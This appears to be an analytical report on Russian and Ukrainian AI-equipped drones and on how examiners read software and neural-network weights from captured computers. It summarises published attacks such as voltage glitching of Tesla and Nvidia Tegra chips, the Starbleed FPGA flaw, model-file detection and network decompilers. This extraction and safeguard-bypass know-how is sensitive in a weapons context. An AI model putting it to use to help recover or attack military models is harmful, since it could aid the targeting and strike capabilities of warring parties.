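| Lancet | In the database by November 2026; press reports are older | Nvidia module, usually identified as a Jetson TX2 | Camera | None reported | That the module keeps a chosen target in view |
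| V2U | 9 June 2025 | Jetson Orin on a Chinese Leetop board | Camera with a Sony sensor, rangefinder, one GPS receiver | None reported | Navigation by terrain images; how the drone selects targets |
| Shahed MS series | June 2025 | Jetson Orin | Infrared camera, satellite-navigation receiver | None reported | Recognition and automatic choice of targets |
| S-71M Monochrome | 12 August 2026 | Jetson Orin | None reported | None reported | Any use of AI, perhaps in the final approach |
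| Molniya | July and August 2026 | Jetson Orin | Camera | Terrain images and code listing target types, according to Ukrainian officials | The exact target on 6 July; whether Ukraine has the weights |

### Lancet and V2U

The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target. An operator normally picks the target from the drone's video, and the computer can then help keep it in view during the dive. Kramer calls this "last mile" AI and notes that both sides used it in several drones before fully autonomous ones appeared. Tracking a target this way can involve a neural network, but engineers built trackers long before neural networks were good at the task. Some trackers simply search each new frame for the patch of pixels that most resembles the target in the previous one. An Nvidia module in a Lancet therefore doesn't show that the drone has an onboard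 model to recover.

The V2U is better documented. Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine, when Defence Intelligence published its teardown in June 2025. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* gives it a wingspan of 1.2 metres, a payload of up to 3.5 kg and a cruising speed of 60 km/h for up to an hour. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that its computer is a Leetop A203 with a Jetson Orin, the processor that would run a neural network. The Russian site www1.ru, in *The latest kamikaze drone with an American Nvidia Jetson Orin processor* (2025), also reports a Jetson Orin but names the board as an A603. Russia may have used both boards, or one of the reports may have the number wrong.

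The parts list also includes a Chinese-made solid-state drive. The published findings don't describe its contents or mention whether the files were encrypted.

Because the drone had only one GPS receiver, Defence Intelligence concluded that Russia was probably moving away from satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams. It assumed that the V2U instead compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. This can be done without a neural network. In a simple version, the software shifts the camera image across the stored photograph and calculates at each position how well the two agree:

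$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the brightness of one pixel in the camera image, $b_i$ is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the photograph, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages. A perfect match gives $r = 1$, and unrelated pictures give a value near 0. Subtracting the averages and dividing by the spread removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, so an evenly overcast sky has little effect on $r$, but snow or new shadows can lower it. The software takes the position with the highest $r$ as the drone's location.

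The rangefinder offers a second way for the drone to find its position. Bronk and Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, explain in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* that a drone flying low and level can use a laser rangefinder to trace the contour of the ground. If the drone knows its altitude, it can subtract the measured distance to get the height of the ground below. It repeats this along its path, then looks for a line on the stored map with the same rises and dips. This helps at low altitude, where matching pictures can be inaccurate, but flat fields have few rises and dips to match.

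A camera, a rangefinder and a fast computer could belong to a drone that navigates by ordinary calculation. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* infers what the camera and the Jetson "can enable", and the hardware alone supports little more than that. Defence Intelligence went further and called the autonomous search for and selection of targets the drone's key feature. It may have relied on the contents of the drone's drive or on the drone's behaviour at the front, but the published parts list doesn't show which.

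The V2U carries an LTE modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and Defence Intelligence said that a pilot could fly the drone over this link. This complicates Bondar's argument that the V2U acts alone, which relies partly on the drone lacking the parts a pilot would need to control it. Bondar may have considered drones that were built differently, or may have meant only conventional radio control. But the lack of an ordinary control radio is weaker evidence of autonomy when the drone can use a Ukrainian phone network.

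### Shahed MS and Monochrome

Ukrainian forces shot down the MS-series Shahed in Sumy Oblast in June 2025. Besides the infrared camera and the Jetson Orin, the examiners found an Iranian-made Nasir, an eight-channel satellite-navigation receiver that resists jamming. Khrystoforov reports that they also found a radio modem and equipment for sending video, flight data or group commands.

The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov described the drone in much stronger terms, as a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes him, but its headline presents the claim as an allegation. The teardown supports only the claim that the drone sees and analyses, since an infrared camera can detect warm objects at night and a Jetson can analyse its pictures. However,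 a video link also lets a person watch those pictures, and the modem may let that person intervene. In November 2026 Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* described this Shahed as having a video-guidance system, with a Jetson that either guided the final approach or selected a target automatically. The same board can provide both capabilities, though they are quite different.

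A weapon can also choose between targets without AI. Russia has begun fitting some Shaheds with a passive radar seeker, which detects the signals that air-defence radars emit. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine published details of some of the seeker's parts in August 2026. A drone can select a target by turning towards the strongest of several signals, which takes only a few lines of ordinary code. An examiner who removed that drone's computer would find no AI model on it.

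Examiners have published little about the Monochrome beyond the fact that it contains a Jetson. A marking on the module gives its manufacture date as March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), so Russia obtained it after the West had imposed its main export restrictions. Jackson mentions a defence outlet's report that the module handles the missile's final approach, but adds that Ukrainian intelligence has not confirmed this. The manufacture date is useful to a sanctions investigator, but almost no help to someone who wants to hide a building from the missile.

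### The Molniya

The Molniya ("lightning") is a small attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing an autonomous version in the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) reported that in late June Ukrainian interceptor drones brought down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time.

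On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that a Molniya drone with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked an important site. He had seen the same arrangement in the V2U, and had warned earlier that Russia was using that drone to train a neural network, according to Internetua's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026; "This is a bad sign"). Two days later DSnews (2026) reported his statement that Russia was now using the autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. The resemblance to the V2U suggests a common developer or at least a common idea, but two drones with the same parts can run different software.

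On 6 July a Molniya drone, one of about six flying in a group, headed for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station but left it to choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

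Air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had no antennas and carried Nvidia modules. None of the six drones transmitted a radio signal. Investigators then examined a module that, officials told Kramer, held unencrypted terrain images and target code.

Outsiders have confirmed only the hardware. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the remains of two Molniyas that had not exploded, and the newspaper photographed the module inside them. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it was a Jetson Orin. Kramer attributes the findings about the terrain images, the code and the lack of encryption to the officials, and does not report that the newspaper inspected the files.

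Almost all the evidence except the code would fit a simpler drone. A Molniya that flew to a stored position by matching terrain images, with no ability to recognise targets, would also carry a camera, a computer and terrain images. It would need no antenna and send no signals, and it might also hit a wall on the way. The code with the target types distinguishes the drone that the officials described from this simpler one. Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is the best-confirmed evidence, but the code, if the officials described it correctly, is much stronger evidence of how the drone chose its target.

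It is also not certain which drone the code came from. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", and the forensic team did examine wreckage from the fatal strike. But that drone exploded, and Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. If the readable module came from one of the drones that survived, the officials know what the fatal drone was looking for only if both carried the same software. They probably did if they were part of the same series of tests, though developers often change software between test flights.

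Nobody quoted in these accounts says that Ukraine copied the network's weights, ran the model or tested it. A target list provides much less information than the model itself, and it may not match what the drone attacks, because developers often start with a network trained to recognize many classes and add a rule to ignore most of them.

Even so, Ukraine probably has the weights if the examiners copied the drone's whole storage first, as is usual, and the developers hadn't encrypted the model separately. The drone had no radio link, so any network it used had to be on board, probably on the same storage as the code and the terrain images. This conclusion is an inference from the lack of encryption and from ordinary forensic practice, and it doesn't show that anyone got the model to run outside the drone.

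Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". This hints at a closer examination, because a list of targets would not normally reveal that developers had used computer-generated scenes for training. Kramer doesn't give the basis for the statement. Kushnikov could have learned it from file names, comments in the code, leftover training pictures or a source in Russia, or guessed it from the way such systems are usually built.

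Independent checking has made little progress since August. The fact-checking site Snopes published a review of the case on 25 November 2026. According to Jackson, it found no credible evidence that the reporting was false, but withheld a rating because it lacked primary evidence, meaning confirmation from the Russian forces. Russia is unlikely to provide that. Ukraine could settle more of the question by letting an outside laboratory examine a copy of the storage, but it would have to share material that its engineers may still be using.

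### Captured Ukrainian and Western drones

Russia has similar opportunities, because some of Ukraine's AI-guided or partly automated weapons inevitably come down on ground that Russia holds. Meduza cites a statement by former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov that Ukraine is testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Ukranian Drones*, a feature on Ukraine's AI-guided weapons, reports that ground brigades, air defence, intelligence and long-range strike units all have drones with some automated steps, though drones under full human control remain far more common.

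Three Western-backed systems are of particular interest. The Bumblebee is an AI-guided quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Helsing, a German company, makes strike drones. Auterion, an American company, supplies guidance computers that other manufacturers build into their drones. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. If Russia recovered one in a hundred of them from drones that failed to explode, it would have 330 computers to examine.

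Public evidence does not show how much Russian examiners have read from any of these. Calibre Defence lists Helsing among the companies that use Nvidia's Jetson computers, so Russian engineers who open a Helsing drone may find hardware they know well from their own weapons. That would help them identify the board and connect to it. They still might not be able to read the files, because the same module can run with encrypted or unencrypted storage, and Helsing may not have made the same choice as the Molniya's developers.

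Auterion's software builds on PX4, an open-source autopilot, so Russian examiners can study much of the basic flight control without recovering a wreck. They would need the contents of the device to study the company's own tracking software and any trained weights.

*Ukranian Drones* reports that Ukrainian developers have connected several drones through a shared app, so that pilots can hand over control to one another or arrange attacks in close succession. As with Anduril's Lattice, the program that coordinates the attack may run on a tablet or a server behind Ukrainian lines rather than on the drones.

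A captured drone may also carry explosives or malware meant for Russian examiners. This risk probably slows their work and makes them less willing to connect a recovered computer to their own equipment, but it doesn't prevent a careful laboratory from examining the storage.

Ukraine describes its War&Sanctions portal as the only open database of its kind in the world, so Russia seems to have no public counterpart. Russian outlets have sometimes relied on Ukrainian sources even for reports about Russia's own weapons. Lenta.ru (2026) cited Beskrestnov's Telegram channel when it reported on 1 July that a Molniya had attacked without a pilot. Russia also has less to gain from publishing lists of parts. Ukraine can show a Jetson to American officials and ask them to stop the trade, but Russia has nobody to ask for sanctions against a German drone maker.

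### What each side chooses to publish

Ukraine publishes hardware findings when publicity is useful to it, mainly as a way to put economic pressure on Russia. The announcement about the Monochrome ends with an appeal for stronger sanctions, and the one about the V2U came with details of two Russian and two Chinese companies that had supplied or assembled parts. Ukraine loses little by publishing a serial number, because Russia already knows what it put into the drone and cannot quickly replace a component it has to import.

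With software, however, Ukraine has the same reason as Iran to hide what it can read, at least until its units have used any weakness that its examiners find. Матюшенко describes the marines' workshop as hidden from outsiders, but according to the article's headline, the workshop reads the code of Russian drones. The public therefore knows that such work exists, but the useful results may still be secret.

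The disclosure about the Molniya is an exception. When Ukrainian officials told a newspaper that the module was unencrypted, they also gave Russia a reason to encrypt later ones. They may have decided that publicity about three dead civilians and an American computer was worth more than continued access. They may also have already copied what they needed or expected Russia to add encryption anyway. The seven weeks between the strike and the article were enough time to study the files.

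Silence is therefore poor evidence that examiners failed. Let $R$ mean that they have read a weapon's weights, and $S$ that they have announced nothing. Bayes' rule gives the odds of $R$ once an outsider takes the silence into account:

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\text{not } R \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \text{not } R)}$$

Honest examiners who have not read the weights will announce nothing, so the probability of silence given failure is 1. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that the examiners have read them. If examiners announce nine out of ten successes, silence lowers the probability of success from 50% to about 9%. If they announce only one in ten, silence lowers it to 47%. The real rate is unknown, but one in ten seems closer to the truth for a militarily useful model. The same reasoning applies to Russia's silence about the Bumblebee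 or a Helsing drone.

False or exaggerated announcements distort the record in the other direction. Klochkov's description made the new Russian Shahed sound more capable than the teardown had shown. Such exaggeration may help Ukraine obtain air defences and sanctions against Russia. Manufacturers also have an interest, because an interceptor drone is easier to sell if the weapons it defeats use AI. The report of the first interceptions of AI-equipped Molniyas names two products of the Ukrainian company General Cherry.

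The public record also includes hardly any failed attempts to read captured computers. If Ukraine disclosed that it could not decrypt a Russian drive, Russia would learn that its protection worked. Russia has the same reason to keep quiet about Ukrainian drives. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of captured computers examiners manage to read, because they know neither the number of successes nor the number of attempts.

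## Reading software and weights from storage

Armies don't usually disclose which captured computers they have read, but civilian researchers publish their results on phones, cars and commercial AI boards, often with success rates. Much of that hardware resembles what examiners find in drones, and one of the boards, the Jetson TX2, is the module usually identified in the Lancet. The easiest way to extract a neural network from any of these devices is to copy the device's storage. The owner can make this much harder, mostly by turning on the hardware's built-in protections.

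### Unencrypted storage

Examiners can copy an unencrypted drive from a wreck much as they would copy one from a broken laptop, then open any file on it, including the model. Ukrainian officials described the Molniya's module as unencrypted, so its examiners probably had to do little more than this to read it.

Finding the network among thousands of other files is also fairly easy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does this for phone apps. It searches the code for the names of common AI libraries, then looks for large files with typical endings or folder names. The team checked samples by hand and found that 91% of the files picked out from Chinese app stores and 97% of those from Google Play were models. Searching by file name alone would have missed many, because 24 of 100 apps followed no clear naming convention.

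The same program estimates whether a file is encrypted by measuring its entropy, which is how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of bytes with the value $i$. A file that uses all values equally often, as a well-encrypted file does, scores the maximum of 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the team treated anything above 7.99 as encrypted. Compressed files also score high, so the program first excludes them by file type. An examiner can therefore tell soon after copying a drive whether it holds a readable network or one that needs a key.

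Experience with a particular device speeds up the search. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla said it could not find data from the car's Autopilot computer. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes the Washington Post's account of how the plaintiffs' lawyers gave a copy of the computer's storage to a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Using a laptop, he found the key data, marked for deletion, within minutes. Someone unfamiliar with Tesla computers would have needed much longer. For the same reason, Ukrainian examiners should be able to search their fiftieth drone of one type far faster than their first.

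### Secure boot and encryption at rest

On a Jetson, secure boot starts with a small program that Nvidia builds permanently into the chip. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, this program checks the next piece of start-up software against keys stored in the chip's fuses, which are memory cells that the owner can write only once. Each piece then checks the one after it. If somebody changes a piece, its signature no longer matches and the device will not run it.

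Secure boot can stop a finder from running their own software on the module, but it doesn't hide the data on the drive. The finder can still unplug the drive and read it elsewhere. Encryption at rest protects against this.

NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* describes where the key sits. The key that encrypts the data is stored on the drive itself, in the header, but in encrypted form. A passphrase unlocks it, and the module computes this passphrase afresh at every start, in a protected part of the processor that ordinary programs cannot read. The calculation has two steps:

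$$K_1 = \mathrm{KDF}(K_0,\ \text{chip number}), \qquad P = \mathrm{KDF}(K_1,\ \text{disk number})$$

KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards but practically impossible to reverse. $K_0$ is a secret that the owner loads into the module in an encrypted package, and $P$ is the passphrase. Because the calculation includes the chip number, a drive from one module won't open in another, even if both have the same $K_0$.

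If modules share the same $K_0$, a finder who extracts it from one drone can probably compute the passphrase of any other, because the chip number and disk number are only identifiers and the owner can't rely on keeping them secret. Loading a different secret into each drone prevents this, but someone has to generate and manage all those secrets.

An autonomous weapon can hardly rely on a person to enter a password, so an intact module unlocks its own drive as soon as it has power. NVIDIA acknowledges that disk encryption protects a drive that somebody removes but doesn't stop an attacker who finds a hole in a running program or has stolen a login. On some modules, such access is enough to obtain the network. *Tessera* (2026) reports a test on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older and larger module, in which a process with administrator rights copied the weights of three networks from working memory,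 byte for byte, without exploiting any flaw in the operating system.

The two protections therefore depend on each other:

| Protection switched on | Drive read in another computer | Original module started with the finder's software |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Files readable | Works |
| Secure boot only | Files readable | Blocked |
| Encryption only | Files unreadable | Works, and may give away the passphrase |
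| Both | Files unreadable | Blocked, unless the finder has a flaw to exploit |

NVIDIA leaves disk encryption and secure boot for the buyer to switch on. According to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption*, buyers should enable encryption with a setting when they load the software and replace the sample key that comes with it. A developer who forgets to replace the key gets an encrypted drive but little protection, since anyone can download the sample. The newer edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* lists more steps: the buyer has to generate a signing key and several other keys, burn them into the fuses and load signed software. NVIDIA warns that nobody can reset a fuse once it is burned, so a mistake can ruin a module, and a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to put off the work.

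Some older modules don't support Nvidia's disk encryption. In *Rootfs encryption with dm-crypt on Jetson Nano with eMMC variant*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, asau asked about encrypting an original Jetson Nano and was told that the module doesn't support it. The buyer would have to build another form of encryption.

A module's name in a parts list therefore shows, at most, which protections its owner could have used. A Jetson Orin supports both, but its owner may not have switched on either.

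### How often phone apps gave up their networks

Phone apps provide the largest sample of how developers protect neural networks on devices that other people hold. In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2021, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores. They found 1,468 that ran networks on the phone, and in 602 of these (41%) the network was unencrypted.

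For protected apps, the team ran the app on its own phone and copied the network from working memory after the app had decrypted it. The team reports success with 66% of them, but also reports that the 18 distinct networks it extracted appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of all protected apps. The most likely explanation is that the team ran only some of the protected apps. Some developers had encrypted their network several times or encrypted the program code as well, but this did not prevent extraction because the app had to decrypt everything before using it.

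Eighteen networks could appear in 347 apps because many app makers buy functions such as face recognition from the same few companies. Drone makers that buy guidance software from one supplier, as Auterion's customers do, could face the same problem, because anyone who reads that software in one drone may have read the software used in all their drones.

Later studies used larger samples and had mixed results. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews several of them, the largest of which covers more than 200,000 Android apps and 16,500 extracted models. Extracting the model directly from the app's installation package worked for about 49% of models. More advanced methods, which use working memory or side channels, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. Other laboratory results, including those on Jetsons, may therefore not hold outside the laboratory.

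The review also describes DeMistify, a tool that reused the models of 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). It finds the part of the app that loads and runs the model and reuses that part unchanged, bypassing licence checks, so it doesn't need to decode the model file. An examiner could similarly run a drone's own recognition program on a bench and feed it pictures without understanding the file format.

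Developers do not seem to have become much more careful. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes extracting a network from SafetyCore, a Google component that detects sensitive images on Android phones, by examining only the stored files. It adds that encryption would only have delayed the attack until the phone loaded the model. *THEMIS* (2025) cites earlier findings that most networks on phones lack protection, and proposes adding watermarks, hidden marks that let an owner prove that a copy is stolen. A watermark may help a company in court, but it does not stop an enemy army from using the model.

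These rates don't carry over directly to weapons. The researchers had working phones under their full control, while an examiner may have only part of a circuit board. Weapon developers also have more reason to encrypt, because they know the enemy will capture some of their devices. But two in five app developers left their models unprotected even though they had money at stake.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

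Tesla's Autopilot is the closest civilian parallel to a well-protected captured weapon. Its computer runs neural networks on images from several cameras and helps steer the vehicle. In 2023 Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, got past its secure boot. They used a board from a scrapped car and tools worth about 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, which relays an interview in Der Spiegel.

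A security processor on Tesla's chip checks the software's signature before the main processors may run it. The students attacked this check with voltage faults. If a processor's supply voltage drops for an instant, the processor may skip an instruction or get a wrong result, and if that happens during a signature check, it may accept software it should have rejected. The students used such faults to make the computer start a version of Linux that let them log in, without having to forge a signature or guess a key.

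The attack took more work than the price of the tools suggests. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that the team spent several months adjusting its circuit and had to modify the board repeatedly, which risked making it unstable. Once they got in, they still faced files in Tesla's own formats and further software protections. Keysight thinks any professional hardware laboratory could easily repeat the result with commercial tools. It sells chip-testing equipment, so it has an interest in saying so, but the team consisted of three doctoral students, and a military laboratory should at least be able to match them.

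In *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the Chaos Computer Club's summary of their conference talk, the students said they could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also obtained several cryptographic keys, including one unique to that board that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. They recovered a deleted video that had not been overwritten and found a hidden "Executive Mode" for hands-free driving. Some of the data remained encrypted. Neither the summary nor Keysight's account lists decrypted network weights, so the 2023 work showed the recovery of software and data, but not of a usable model.

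The team came closer with the next generation of the computer, Hardware 4. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, report that much the same attack worked, because Tesla had added no new defence against it. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. That sounds like a low rate, but the equipment made 33 attempts per second. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

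$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.00486$ and $n = 1000$, the chance of at least one success is 99.2%, and a thousand attempts take half a minute. It takes months to find conditions under which the attack succeeds at all.

Tesla encrypts the storage in this computer and also encrypts the weights separately. Its servers send the weights encrypted, and the decrypted weights never leave the neural processor's secure memory. But the key to the weights passes through the ordinary memory of another small processor on the chip, and the team lists this key among the things an attacker can extract. The deepest keys, which the chip uses without copying them into memory, seemed to be safe. The team showed a way to get the key to the weights, but the presentation doesn't include decrypted weights, so the team inferred the danger to them. The inference is strong because an attacker with the key and the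 encrypted file would have what they need to decrypt the weights.

The Berlin team's board came from a scrapped car and still worked, but few boards from crashed drones will. However, a state at war may collect hundreds of drones of the same type. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point out that if a secret is the same in every unit, any unit serves the attacker equally well. Weights are normally the same across a production run. By the formula above, if only one wreck in twenty has a working computer and crashes damage the computers independently, fifty wrecks give a 92% chance of at least one that works, though more wrecks don't help against encryption that the examiner can't break on any of them.

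Breier and Hou also note that the first attacker may need weeks or months to characterise a chip, while a follower needs only the published method and the same equipment, which starts at tens of dollars for voltage faults. They examined ten published attacks on car electronics. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four attacked an encryption calculation. Key length is a poor measure of how safe a captured model is, because attackers mostly bypass the encryption, as the Berlin students did.

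### Older Jetsons and programmable chips

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), from the same university, had already attacked a chip used in flying weapons. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes how they used voltage faults on Nvidia's Tegra X2, the processor of the Jetson TX2. They found a hidden start-up program that Nvidia uses for testing and disables before sale, and re-enabled it with a fault. This let them run their own code with the highest privileges and read out the chip's first start-up program and keys that decrypt later stages of the start-up.

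Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that faults affect the Tegra X2 and earlier chips. The flaw is in the hardware, so a software update can't easily remove it. If the module in the Lancet is a TX2, as most reports state, the drone's builders could not have relied fully on the module's secure boot, whatever settings they chose.

Nvidia also told the team that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The Jetson Orin in Russia's newer weapons came out several years after the TX2, so the 2021 result is not evidence that the same attack works on an Orin. Attacks on other chips have shown that countermeasures against faults can fail, but someone would still have to demonstrate this on an Orin.

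In the Tegra study, Bittner and colleagues practised on a module and development board that anyone could buy, and leaked source code for an earlier Nvidia chip greatly improved their understanding of the newer one. When a drone or missile uses commercial parts, military examiners can also practise on new modules, ruining a dozen if necessary, and work on the recovered one only after their method succeeds.

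Some weapons use programmable chips (FPGAs) instead of, or alongside, an ordinary processor. Each time an FPGA starts, it loads a configuration file that determines how its logic cells connect, so anyone who reads the file has the circuit design. An FPGA can run a neural network, though in weapons it often processes radio or navigation signals.

In 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar disclosed Starbleed, a flaw in the encryption of these files on two generations of chips from Xilinx, a leading maker now owned by AMD. The chip decrypts its own configuration, and the researchers found they could alter the encrypted file to make the chip output the decrypted contents, without needing the key. The flaw affects the 7 series (Spartan-7, Artix-7, Kintex-7 and Virtex-7) and the older Virtex-6. It is in the silicon, so Xilinx could fix it only in new chips.

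Teardowns of Russian weapons since 2022 have repeatedly found Xilinx chips. Many Xilinx chips don't have the Starbleed flaw, so the examiner needs the part number to tell whether it applies. The examiner also has to check whether the developers encrypted the configuration. If they didn't, the file can be read without exploiting the flaw. Even a decrypted configuration may lack the weights, because developers often store the weights of larger networks in a separate memory chip.

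### From a file to a working network

Once examiners have a readable file, their next problem is its format. An open exchange format such as ONNX is best because free software can display the model as a diagram, which gives examiners white-box knowledge of it almost at once.

On a Jetson, developers usually then compile the ONNX file into a TensorRT engine, as the builders of the racing drone did and as *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models on NVIDIA Jetson Nano for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes. To build the engine, TensorRT times several ways of calculating each layer on the hardware and keeps the fastest, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024). The engine contains the weights and the chosen calculations, but the network's original structure is no longer easy to see. A careful developer would then delete the ONNX file from the drone, since it otherwise stays beside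 the engine.

Compiling also changes the numbers. As *NVIDIA AI Aerial* (2025) explains, TensorRT can store weights with fewer digits and merge neighbouring layers. For example, many networks follow a layer with a normalisation step, which subtracts an average $\mu$, divides by a spread $\sigma$, multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$. The compiler can fold all of this into the layer before it:

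$$\gamma\,\frac{(Wx + b) - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = W'x + b', \qquad W' = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}W, \quad b' = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}(b - \mu) + \beta$$

An examiner who reads out $W'$ and $b'$ can't recover the four original numbers, but this hardly matters because the merged layer gives the same outputs as the original layers, apart from tiny rounding errors.

Researchers have built decompilers that turn a compiled network back into an open one. DnD appeared in 2022 and NeuroScope in 2025. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) presents BTD, which recovered full networks, including their weights, from programs for ordinary PC processors. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer decompiler and describes three steps that such tools share.

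The decompiler first works out what kind of layer each piece of machine code calculates. It then recovers the layer's settings. Some of these follow from the sizes of the input and output. For a convolution, the layer type that slides a small filter across the image, the sizes obey

$$O = \left\lfloor \frac{I + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where $I$ and $O$ are the heights of the input and output, $K$ is the filter size, $P$ the width of the border added around the image, and $S$ the step by which the filter moves. The brackets mean rounding down. If the code shows an input of 224, an output of 112 and a filter of 7, the decompiler tries small whole numbers for the other two until it finds that a step of 2 and a border of 3 fit. In the last step, it runs the program once with arbitrary input, records which layer passes data to which, and copies the weights from memory.

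Li and colleagues tested 96 compiled versions of 12 common networks. For the 88 that kept their weights as ordinary decimal numbers, the tool identified the layer type correctly in 99% of cases with one compiler and 98% with another. After the team corrected the remaining errors, the recovered networks produced the same outputs as the originals. In the other eight, the compiler had quantised the weights, rounding them to whole numbers to save memory and time. For these, the recovered network's top prediction matched the original's 72% of the time.

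The quantised networks are harder because each stored whole number must be multiplied by a scale to give the real weight, and the scale can differ from layer to layer. The decompiler couldn't always distinguish these scales from other multiplications in the code, so it estimated them by training on the compiled network's outputs for a set of images. This needs far less data than training a surrogate model from scratch, because the weights are already known except for one scale factor per layer.

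None of these tests used TensorRT. The two compilers, TVM and GLOW, produced code for general-purpose processors, including the ARM type in a Jetson, but a TensorRT engine contains code for the graphics processor, in a format Nvidia has not published. An examiner with an engine from a drone may only be able to run it on a module of the same type, which allows tests of camouflage but doesn't give white-box knowledge.

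Earlier success rates may also be too high. Li and colleagues found that more than half of BTD's training data for one compiler also appeared in its test data. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it identified only about 55% to 80% of layers correctly, depending on the compiler and version. It still recovered every network with enough manual correction, so better tools mainly save labour.

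Much of that saving comes from AI. NeuroDeX uses GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model from 2024, to identify which of several layer types a piece of decompiled code calculates or what a particular setting is. It doesn't need the compiler version, for which BTD needed specially trained models. These tasks are narrow, and reading all the software of an unfamiliar drone is a bigger job. But current models are far better than GPT-4o at understanding code, so these results probably understate what an examiner can automate today. The gain should be largest for tasks like making sense of undocumented formats, which slowed the Berlin team. AI can't help an examiner read a properly encrypted drive without the key.

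Defenders can make the compiled code harder to read. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) proposes hiding a network's calculations in this way. MBA stands for mixed Boolean-arithmetic, a technique that replaces simple sums with equivalent but confusing ones. With whole numbers, for example,

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2\,(x \wedge y)$$

where $\oplus$ and $\wedge$ compare the two numbers bit by bit. A program can apply such replacements repeatedly until an addition fills a page. The extra calculations cost time, which a drone with a small processor may not have, and an examiner can still run the result without understanding it.

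### Recovering the sensor configuration

A recovered network works correctly only if its input images are in the same form as its training images. Cameras usually deliver brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many developers divide these by 255 before passing them to the network. If an examiner doesn't know this and skips the division, the term $Wx$ in the first layer, $y = f(Wx + b)$, is 255 times too large, while $b$ is unchanged and has almost no influence. Later layers then receive numbers unlike any in training, and the network may detect a truck in an empty field or miss one in plain view.

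The examiner may find the right settings in a readable file or in the program code on the same drive. If the code is compiled, a specialist can decompile the steps before the network, which are usually short. If that fails, the examiner can guess the settings. There are only a few common ways to scale brightness, two usual orders for the colours and a handful of ways to fit a wide picture into a square. That makes perhaps a few dozen combinations, far fewer than the possible values of a 128-bit key. The examiner runs each combination on pictures of ordinary trucks and keeps the one that gives the best detections.

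Infrared cameras are more difficult than daylight cameras. Many measure heat in thousands of steps, which the software reduces to 256 shades by a rule that can depend on the whole scene. There are many more plausible rules to test, and fewer public infrared pictures to test them on. Without the code, an examiner would have a harder time with the infrared camera in the MS-series Shahed than with the Molniya's daylight camera.

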